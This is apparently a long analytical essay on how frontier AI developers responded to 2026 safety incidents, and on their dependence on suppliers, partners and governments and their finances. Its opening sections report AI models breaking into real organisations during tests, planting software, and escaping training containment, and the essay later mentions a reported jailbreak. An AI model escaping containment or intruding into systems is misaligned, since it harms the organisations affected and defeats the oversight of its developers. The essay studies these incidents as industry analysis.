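Anthropic had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. Mythos 5 had planted software that ran on 15 systems. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

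Anthropic stopped particular activities, while OpenAI stopped whole categories of training. This could mean Anthropic had a better idea of where the danger was, or that it was less willing to fall behind. Its later decision to delay a pretraining run until January was a bigger concession, but it came four months after the disclosure, and Anthropic presented it as part of a wider plan for pacing.

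Neither Google nor Meta has given the public an account of its incidents as detailed as OpenAI's, so there is much less to compare. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so the problem extends beyond two companies. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. That was a precaution before release and may have had nothing to do with an accident. Google kept releasing Gemini models through the autumn. A company that discloses its accidents will look more dangerous than one that doesn't, at least for a while, which gives every developer a reason to say less.

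### Which changes have lasted

The test for real strategic change sets a six-month wait after OpenAI's disclosure, and that wait ends on 21 January 2027. "Lasting" in this table therefore means only that the change was still in place in early December.

| Company and response | What it affects | Position by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-week pause, largest run held until 28 August | Training plans | Training resumed | Reversed |
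| OpenAI: 11-day pause in September | Training plans | Training resumed on 1 October | Reversed |
| OpenAI: no internet access in frontier training, compulsory monitoring | Training plans | Part of the safeguards it published in November | Lasting |
| OpenAI: 5% to 10% of compute moved to safety | Spending | One figure, from September | Unclear |
| OpenAI: staff moved to security and alignment | Staffing | No later count | Unclear |
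| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Releases | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, with mixed alignment results | Unclear |
| OpenAI: outside investigation | Binding rules | Voluntary, with no power to stop a model | Unclear |
| Anthropic: some tests and riskier training halted | Training plans | Planned to last several weeks | Unclear |
| Google: no detailed public response | None known | New models throughout the autumn | Unclear |
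| Meta: a Muse model delayed | Releases | Newer Muse models now on sale | Unclear |

A pause can succeed even if it is later reversed, provided the company stopped to repair something and repaired it before starting again. OpenAI's September pause seems to fit this description, since attacks on its own defences revealed real flaws. The August pause is harder to defend, because another model escaped only 23 days after the largest run began. The two models may have been unrelated, but OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening the environment that was supposed to contain them.

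### Do accidents warn the whole industry?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. On a hopeful reading, companies learn from each other's accidents as well as their own. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents nine days after OpenAI's admission, although some of the tests were months old. OpenAI's candour most likely prompted the disclosure, because it gave Anthropic an obvious reason to search its records and made silence more embarrassing. By September the heads of both companies were promising to give outside evaluators access.

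On a pessimistic reading, an accident interrupts development only briefly before competition drives decisions again. OpenAI had all its training running again ten weeks after it admitted responsibility. It released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and, as Bloomberg pointed out, just before Anthropic's stock market debut. Nobody has shown that competition set the date of either restart. But OpenAI finished the year level with Anthropic on Epoch's index, so the pauses never forced it to choose between safety and its place at the frontier.

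I find the pessimistic reading more persuasive about speed, and the hopeful one about containment. The company has selfish reasons to keep isolating and monitoring its agents, because both protect its own network and get its training runs back sooner. A longer slowdown would mainly benefit everyone else. I would change my mind about speed only if the company stayed paused after finishing the repairs, while a rival pulled ahead.

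### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania changed the entire nuclear power industry. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open. Operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped.

As at OpenAI, someone had foreseen the problem. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and wasn't seriously damaged. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that an engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had warned his colleagues more than a year before the accident. The operators at Three Mile Island never received the new instructions he wanted.

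Within nine months the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the utilities cooperated because they believed another serious accident at any plant could close reactors everywhere. INPO shared its ratings with the heads of all the utilities, so a badly run plant embarrassed its chief executive in front of his peers. A poor rating could also raise the cost of insurance.

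Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear power industry. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board of the plant's owner that the company's management was at fault, and the company's leaders left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator's power to close a plant.

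AI developers face a shared danger, as American nuclear utilities did in 1979, but they lack most of the utilities' other circumstances. The utilities were mostly regional monopolies, so one that closed a plant for repairs didn't lose its customers to a faster competitor. In Gan's model, they had the hazard externality but hardly any contest for a prize. Their reactors also changed slowly, so a lesson from one plant was still useful at another ten years later. A frontier model may be obsolete within months, and its successor may fail in a new way.

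The sharpest contrast is probably with the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was shut for refuelling when the one beside it melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't let it restart until October 1985, six and a half years after the accident. OpenAI decided for itself when its training was safe to resume, and its longest complete pause lasted about two weeks.

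## Dependence on suppliers, partners and governments

OpenAI chose the date on which it restarted its training. Anthropic had no such choice in June 2026, when its two best models stayed off until the US government let it switch them back on. Every frontier developer relies on outsiders who can disrupt its plans, and two questions show how heavily it relies on each of them. How much would it cost to lose this party, and how quickly could the developer replace it? As a rough formula:

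exposure = loss per week × weeks needed to find a replacement

Suppose Halden, the invented developer, earns $200 million a week. If a customer that brings in 10% of this leaves and Halden takes five weeks to replace the revenue, it loses $100 million. If it loses a data centre that supports an equal share of sales and takes 60 weeks to find another, it loses $1.2 billion.

Anthropic's customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. While that lasts, Anthropic can quickly sell a departing customer's capacity to someone else. Replacing the chips themselves takes much longer, because the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can rent some at short notice, but usually at a higher price.

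Using chips from several designers only partly protects an AI developer from losing its supply. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a dispute with one of them would disrupt its work but not stop it. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for all four, and rebuilding its factories would take at least several years.

The danger with investors is that they refuse to provide more money, since they can't take back what they have already paid for shares. Anthropic could wait a while if that happened. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that it had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June. A developer can do without its home government's business, but that government is still the hardest party to replace because no other government can issue the developer's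 export licences.

### How OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its only cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling its technology. By April 2026 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had few alternatives to Microsoft at first, since hardly anyone else would have built supercomputers for a laboratory with almost no revenue, but it renegotiated the partnership as it grew.

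| Date | Main terms | What OpenAI could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion; Azure, its cloud service, becomes OpenAI's only cloud | Train much larger models |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests a reported $10 billion more; Azure stays exclusive | Pay for ChatGPT's growth |
| January 2025 | Microsoft swaps exclusivity on new capacity for a right of first refusal | Rent data centres elsewhere when Microsoft turns down the work |
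| October 2025 | Microsoft holds about 27% of the restructured company and gives up first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy $250 billion of Azure services | Choose any supplier of compute; build some products with other companies |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence stops being exclusive; OpenAI's payments to Microsoft get a total cap and run through 2030 | Sell every product on any cloud |

The October deal gave OpenAI much more choice, but OpenAI also placed a very large order with Microsoft, the supplier it wanted to depend on less. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through an API until somebody reached AGI or until 2032. Lockwood notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until an expert panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

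Because the contract was tied to AGI, a finding that AGI had arrived would have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations and ended some of Microsoft's rights. This gave both companies a financial stake in a judgement that also matters for safety. Before October, OpenAI's own board was to make that judgement. Giving the decision to a panel was an improvement, and the latest terms mostly remove the problem by setting fixed end dates for the payments and the licence.

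Amazon helped bring about the April revision. In February it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had expanded its $38 billion cloud deal with Amazon, according to Index.vn. Quartz cites a Financial Times report that Microsoft was considering suing both companies because it thought the cloud agreement broke its exclusivity. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, had complained to staff that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. Many large companies already buy their computing from Amazon and would rather add a model there than sign up with another cloud.

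Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue when it resells them, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. OpenAI reportedly still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, including revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, up to a total cap. New products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft also keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026), so it could continue using them for years even if the two companies fell out. OpenAI would then lose a large supplier, but since April Microsoft has no longer been its only route to cloud customers.

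### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic avoided relying on a single cloud, but its prospectus describes some very large commitments. The contracts it lists could add up to $807 billion by The New York Times' count. Tom's Hardware compiled the terms, including these:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only if Broadcom defaults |
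| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that never arrives |

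The Amazon and SpaceXAI contracts are similar in size but carry opposite risks. Anthropic owes Amazon a minimum averaging $11 billion a year for ten years, whether or not it uses the chips, so if demand fell, Anthropic would be paying for machines it didn't need. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed bills with customers' freedom to leave.

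Anthropic buys compute from SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that builds Grok, which could leave Anthropic with too little. The deal began in May at $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. The companies had expanded it by October, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December. That is roughly twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the first half of the year.

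Either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic normally plans capacity at least a year ahead, so three months would be far too short to replace this much capacity. Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers*. SpaceX trains its own Grok models and may one day want the chips back, but it would then lose about $37 billion a year, which is a strong reason to keep serving a competitor.

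A sudden loss of chips need not interrupt Anthropic's products. Serving paying and free users took at most about a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and nearly all the rest went to training, research and internal use. The company could keep serving customers by moving chips from research. Safety research would then have to compete for the remaining chips, and the supply contracts don't protect its share.

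### When a supplier or customer is also a rival

Amazon sells Anthropic computing, owns part of it, resells its models and builds competing ones. In April it invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, as part of an agreement in which Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to Augment Pulse. Some of Amazon's investment therefore comes back to it as sales. Google is in much the same position. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Amazon and Google together handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, about $2.16 billion, and kept about 16 cents of every dollar.

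These partners can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could help them compete with it or affect how they allocate scarce chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that the relationships "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and reduce its access to compute. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, America's competition and consumer-protection regulator, had also raised concerns that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google could make it hard for developers to switch cloud providers and could give those providers sensitive information.

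These partners' shares in Anthropic mostly carry no votes, so their influence comes from the contracts rather than from ownership. Anthropic also benefits from having several powerful partners that compete with one another, because a partner that refused to sell Claude would lose some of its cloud customers to a rival that sold it.

Anthropic has also become less dependent on individual buyers. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, though the five largest together made up about a quarter, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. The share of revenue that came through cloud companies was almost unchanged at 48%. Those sales come from many buyers, but a dispute with one cloud company could affect thousands of them.

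One of OpenAI's customers, Cursor, came to belong to a rival. Cursor makes a popular code editor that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. SpaceX held an option to buy the company in 2026, as Tech Jack Solutions noted when SpaceX filed its prospectus, and went ahead with the purchase. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date, which would give Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare.

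The decision makes commercial sense. SpaceX could have used OpenAI's models to make Cursor more attractive while it developed Grok to replace them. A rival that passes along millions of requests also sees the answers. OpenAI gave up some sales to prevent this. Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool.

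Cutting off Cursor would be much riskier for Anthropic, because SpaceX could respond by giving notice that it will end Anthropic's access to its chips. Anthropic depends on SpaceX, a rival, for a large part of its compute, so losing that access would hurt it far more than losing a customer. There is no sign that SpaceX has made such a threat, but Anthropic has to consider the possibility in all its other dealings with the company.

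### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, but the two then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted it for all lawful purposes.

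When the talks failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe or unreliable suppliers out of sensitive systems. The designation lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, accepting the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused. Sam Altman said the department shared OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI said it would keep its own safeguards on the models and involve security-cleared staff, and after public criticism it added explicit wording against deliberately surveilling Americans. The two companies'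 stated limits were therefore closer than the government's treatment of them suggests. The main difference was that OpenAI relied more on existing law and its own technical controls, and less on a contractual right to refuse a lawful use.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had acted unlawfully. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

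The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that since Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the military thought its contract allowed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

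The majority's reasoning could affect other frontier developers too. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and that training is one of the main safeguards against misuse. If a built-in refusal can make a supplier a security risk, a developer that wants military work has a reason to leave such refusals out. The ruling may not last, since by late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

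So far the dispute has had little visible effect on Anthropic's business. The whole contract was worth about 1.2% of the company's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, or a little over two days' sales. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and the end of May. Its prospectus warns that the dispute could still damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection. Defence contractors are the most likely to do so, since dropping Claude altogether may be simpler for them than keeping it out of one part of their work. Nobody has published a good estimate of any lost sales.

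### What the export controls required

The US government's second intervention did far more immediate damage. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

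The department relied on its powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and to require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Using these powers this way was new. For years the department had advised that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the software stayed put. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department didn't yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

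CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. The controls still explain the suspension, because Anthropic said it had no quick way to shut out only foreign nationals. Later events support this explanation. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, and only Mythos came back. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

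Before the suspension, a government partner had reported a jailbreak that could give Fable users abilities close to those of Mythos. Anthropic opposed the suspension. It called the technique simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. The longest withdrawal of a frontier model on sale in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of a developer's restraint.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the partner was Amazon. Amazon had good reason to test a model that it sells to its own customers, and a responsible partner should report a serious weakness. But Amazon was also a competitor, and its report led to 18 days of lost sales for Anthropic. There is no evidence that Amazon made the report to hurt a competitor, but a safety warning can be hard to judge when it comes from a company that both sells the model and competes with its developer.

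To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future releases, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. In a milder case, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to release GPT-5.6 first to only a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers." A government can require testing without also deciding which companies get a useful product early.

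The FTC has opened a broader inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the subject was AI safety. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which METR could not do when it examined the Hugging Face break-in. With those documents, the FTC could find out whether companies' public statements about safety matched what their staff knew. But it usually acts against deception or unfair practices after the fact, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

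### Which dependencies help safety

Close partners have sometimes weakened a developer's safeguards. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board reviewed it. Microsoft at first disputed the account but later confirmed it. Because Microsoft already had the model, OpenAI's caution could protect the public only as far as Microsoft followed the same procedure. Microsoft also pressured the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

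Long supply contracts discourage a developer from pausing training less than their size suggests. The developer would still have to pay for its chips, but it could use them for safety research or, while demand exceeds what it can supply, to serve customers. A pause would therefore cost much less than a complete shutdown, which the contracts would make extremely expensive. A pause could become more expensive if demand fell, because the spare chips would then earn nothing.

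Customers' dependence on the developer may become a bigger obstacle to withdrawing a dangerous model. In a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, cited by ITPro, 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. If that is roughly right, a developer that discovered a serious danger would be under great pressure to keep the model running while it looked for a fix. A safety shutdown is easier when customers can switch suppliers. According to one technology executive, teams that had planned for a model to disappear barely noticed when one did in June.

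Amazon's report is the clearest case of a commercial partner adding to the scrutiny of a developer's model. Amazon had access to the model, the skill to test it, and its own customers to protect. A partner can publish its findings without waiting for the developer's permission, although it may also keep quiet when it profits from sales.

Governments have pushed developers both to restrict their models and to loosen restrictions. The Commerce Department stopped two models within hours and obtained promises about future releases, which no safety framework has allowed an outsider to do. In the same year, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limits that the company considered part of its safety work. Anthropic kept those limits, but the Pentagon's business was worth only about two days of its revenue. A developer that earned a third of its income from the military would have had a much harder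 choice.

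## Whether the money lasts

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because its other customers were already paying it far more. A developer needs a similar financial cushion to pay for safety work and delays, and it has to build one while spending on compute, its largest expense, keeps growing.

### The economics of one model

A developer pays to train a model before the model earns anything. Once the model is on sale, every request brings in money but also uses chips for inference. Most of the income has to arrive within months, because customers soon want something better. By then the developer is already paying to train a successor that usually costs more. A model's profit and the company's cash flow can therefore look very different:

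profit on a model = its revenue − its inference cost − its own training cost

cash flow in a year = revenue − inference cost − the next model's training cost

Suppose a hypothetical developer spends $1 billion training its first model and sells it for one year. Inference costs 40 cents per dollar of revenue. Each new model costs four times as much to train as the last and brings in four times as much revenue.

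| Year | Revenue | Inference | Training the next model | Cash flow | Profit on the model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $1bn | −$1bn | Nothing on sale |
| 2 | $4bn | $1.6bn | $4bn | −$1.6bn | $1.4bn |
| 3 | $16bn | $6.4bn | $16bn | −$6.4bn | $5.6bn |

Both models make a good profit, yet after three years the developer has used up $9 billion of its investors' money. Each model's revenue, minus inference costs, is 2.4 times what the model cost to train. That can fund a successor up to 2.4 times as expensive, but each of this developer's successors costs four times as much as the model before it.

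The developer's finances in year 4 depend on how much revenue its third model, which cost $16 billion to train, brings in. If the model brings in $64 billion as planned and the developer spends only another $16 billion on training, the company adds $22.4 billion in cash that year. If the model brings in $24 billion, $14.4 billion is left after inference costs, which is less than the model cost to train. Such a developer can look financially healthy for years and then lose a great deal on one disappointing model.

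### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.1 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026). But in the first half of 2026, its revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute was less than four times as high.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
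| 2025 | $4.6bn | −$8.1bn | −176% | $41.9bn |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3bn | −$0.7bn | −4% | $80.7bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | +8% | $66.3bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −3% | $23.3bn |

The annual net loss figures come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and the quarterly ones from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. US rules require a company to have audited full-year accounts before it lists its shares, but its interim figures may be unaudited. Anthropic's third-quarter figures are unaudited, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

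Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss came mostly from the rising value of its own shares. About $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and the shares promised in exchange become worth $3 billion, it records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid no one. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

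The operating result is a better guide to the business, but it also needs careful reading. The third quarter included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Anthropic also incurred a real cost when it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. The company's preferred measure, the adjusted operating margin, was about 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The donation charge probably explains most of the roughly $3 billion gap between that figure and the unadjusted margin of −3%.

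Serving customers is very profitable. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents, most of which went to training and research. Outsiders can't work out the profit on a single model, because Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose what each model cost.

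Anthropic's cash has held up well. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. But it ordered most of this year's compute when it was a much smaller company, and it has hardly begun to pay for its next stage of growth.

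### Reconciling the compute commitments

Published totals for what Anthropic has agreed to spend differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $265.6bn | Minimum purchases at 30 June, without equipment leases |
| About $475bn | $314bn of purchase commitments at 30 September, plus $161bn of equipment leases through Broadcom |
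| $518bn | Deals with six partners in a September draft of the prospectus |
| $782–807bn | Every deal named in the October prospectus, including some that Anthropic can cancel and some without a fixed price |
| $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases up to 2045, from November |

Three deals account for most of the gap between the high estimate of $807 billion and the lower one of about $475 billion. Subtracting $150 billion for Google chips and $20 billion for AMD's, neither of which has a fixed price, and the $120.5 billion SpaceXAI contract, which has a short notice period, leaves $516.5 billion. The remaining $41 billion may reflect contracts that were still conditional on 30 September or that Anthropic signed later. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) similarly warns that the larger figure mixes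 firm commitments with possible spending.

The $895.4 billion is the most authoritative total, but it leaves out the Google and AMD deals that have no fixed price. Those deals bring Anthropic's plans to more than $1 trillion. The deals named in October account for only about $640 billion of the official figure. The rest probably includes long leases on data centres, since payments continue until 2045.

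The timing of payments is a better guide to whether a company can pay its bills than a total spread over 19 years. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion a year.

| Period | Average obligation per year | Share of annualised third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | 103% |
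| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116bn | 171% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30bn | 44% |
| Whole period | $46.5bn | 69% |

Spending will probably vary around these averages within each period because suppliers will deliver the capacity in stages. The figure after 2030 is low only because Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of the contracts it will need for those years.

Anthropic would need about $143 billion of revenue a year to cover $116 billion of compute, before paying any staff, because partner fees and marketing take about 19 cents of each dollar. That is 2.1 times its third-quarter rate. Revenue would reach that level in about two years if it grew by 10% a quarter, or in six months at the third quarter's 47% growth.

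### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI is privately held and doesn't publish accounts. Much of what outsiders know about its finances comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, end of November | $50bn | Unnamed people |
| Target for the fourth quarter | About $62bn | Calculated from an unnamed person's statement that revenue was nearly 20% short |
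| Money on the balance sheet, end of September | Over $130bn | OpenAI |
| Annualised advertising revenue | $3bn | OpenAI |
| Compute commitments by the end of the decade | About $750bn | The Journal, without a named source |
| Cash burn | No figure, but losses "far more" than Anthropic's | The Journal, without a named source |

If OpenAI spent the $750 billion evenly between October 2026 and the end of 2030, it would spend about $176 billion a year, or 3.5 times its annualised revenue. The same calculation for Anthropic gives 1.6 times. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's revenue figure combines subscriptions with a projection of recent usage, and nobody has published how much of its $750 billion is binding. Still, the gap is so large that better data is unlikely to reverse it.

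OpenAI's sales also show how quickly a model's appeal can fade. They surged after GPT-6 came out in September, then stalled for two months. The Journal's sources mostly blame the weak reception of GPT-6.2, but that model didn't go on sale until 17 November, so it can't explain the stall in October. Cancelling GPT-6.1's October release was OpenAI's best act of restraint this year, but it may have contributed to the stall and cost the company revenue.

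Google and Meta can pay for frontier models with profits from their older businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025 and Meta about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. Both have also borrowed to build data centres, but neither needs its AI models to make money soon. Google also has a hedge in its stake in Anthropic, which is worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Neither company reports how much it spends on AI safety.

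### What the listing changed

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier. It also raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The market was falling at the time, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that investors' estimates of the company's value had dropped from as much as $2 trillion in early October. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that employees and lenders could still claim.

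The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of this. Anthropic received the rest, plus $26 billion from a separate sale to companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. In total, it raised almost $118 billion before fees. Added to its September cash, that makes about $249 billion.

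The listing should also make future capital cheaper. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, at 9% interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. On the full amount, the higher rate would add almost $1.7 billion of interest a year. Amodei told CNBC he hopes Anthropic will earn an investment-grade credit rating, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). With that rating, the company could borrow on better terms from lenders who aren't also its suppliers.

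Disclosure has improved as well. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page prospectus describes risks. In the prospectus, Anthropic admits that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, which supports Trout's case for a specialised insurer. In the November filing, the company disclosed that it was considering requiring human review of some research decisions.

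Investors can sue a listed company over misleading statements, which gives outsiders a new way to punish false claims about safety. The damages can be far larger than California's $1 million fines. But a company can protect itself by warning about every risk in general terms. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to give up money for safety.

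Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so they can't order Anthropic to hurry. They influence it through the share price. Many employees own stock, so a long fall in the price would make them harder to keep, and it would also make raising money more expensive. Existing holders will be able to sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). That will give many staff a close interest in the price.

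### How investors reacted to the delay

The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, fell below the offer price within a week, and touched $73.85 on 25 November. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its training delay, they rose 15.9% to $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value.

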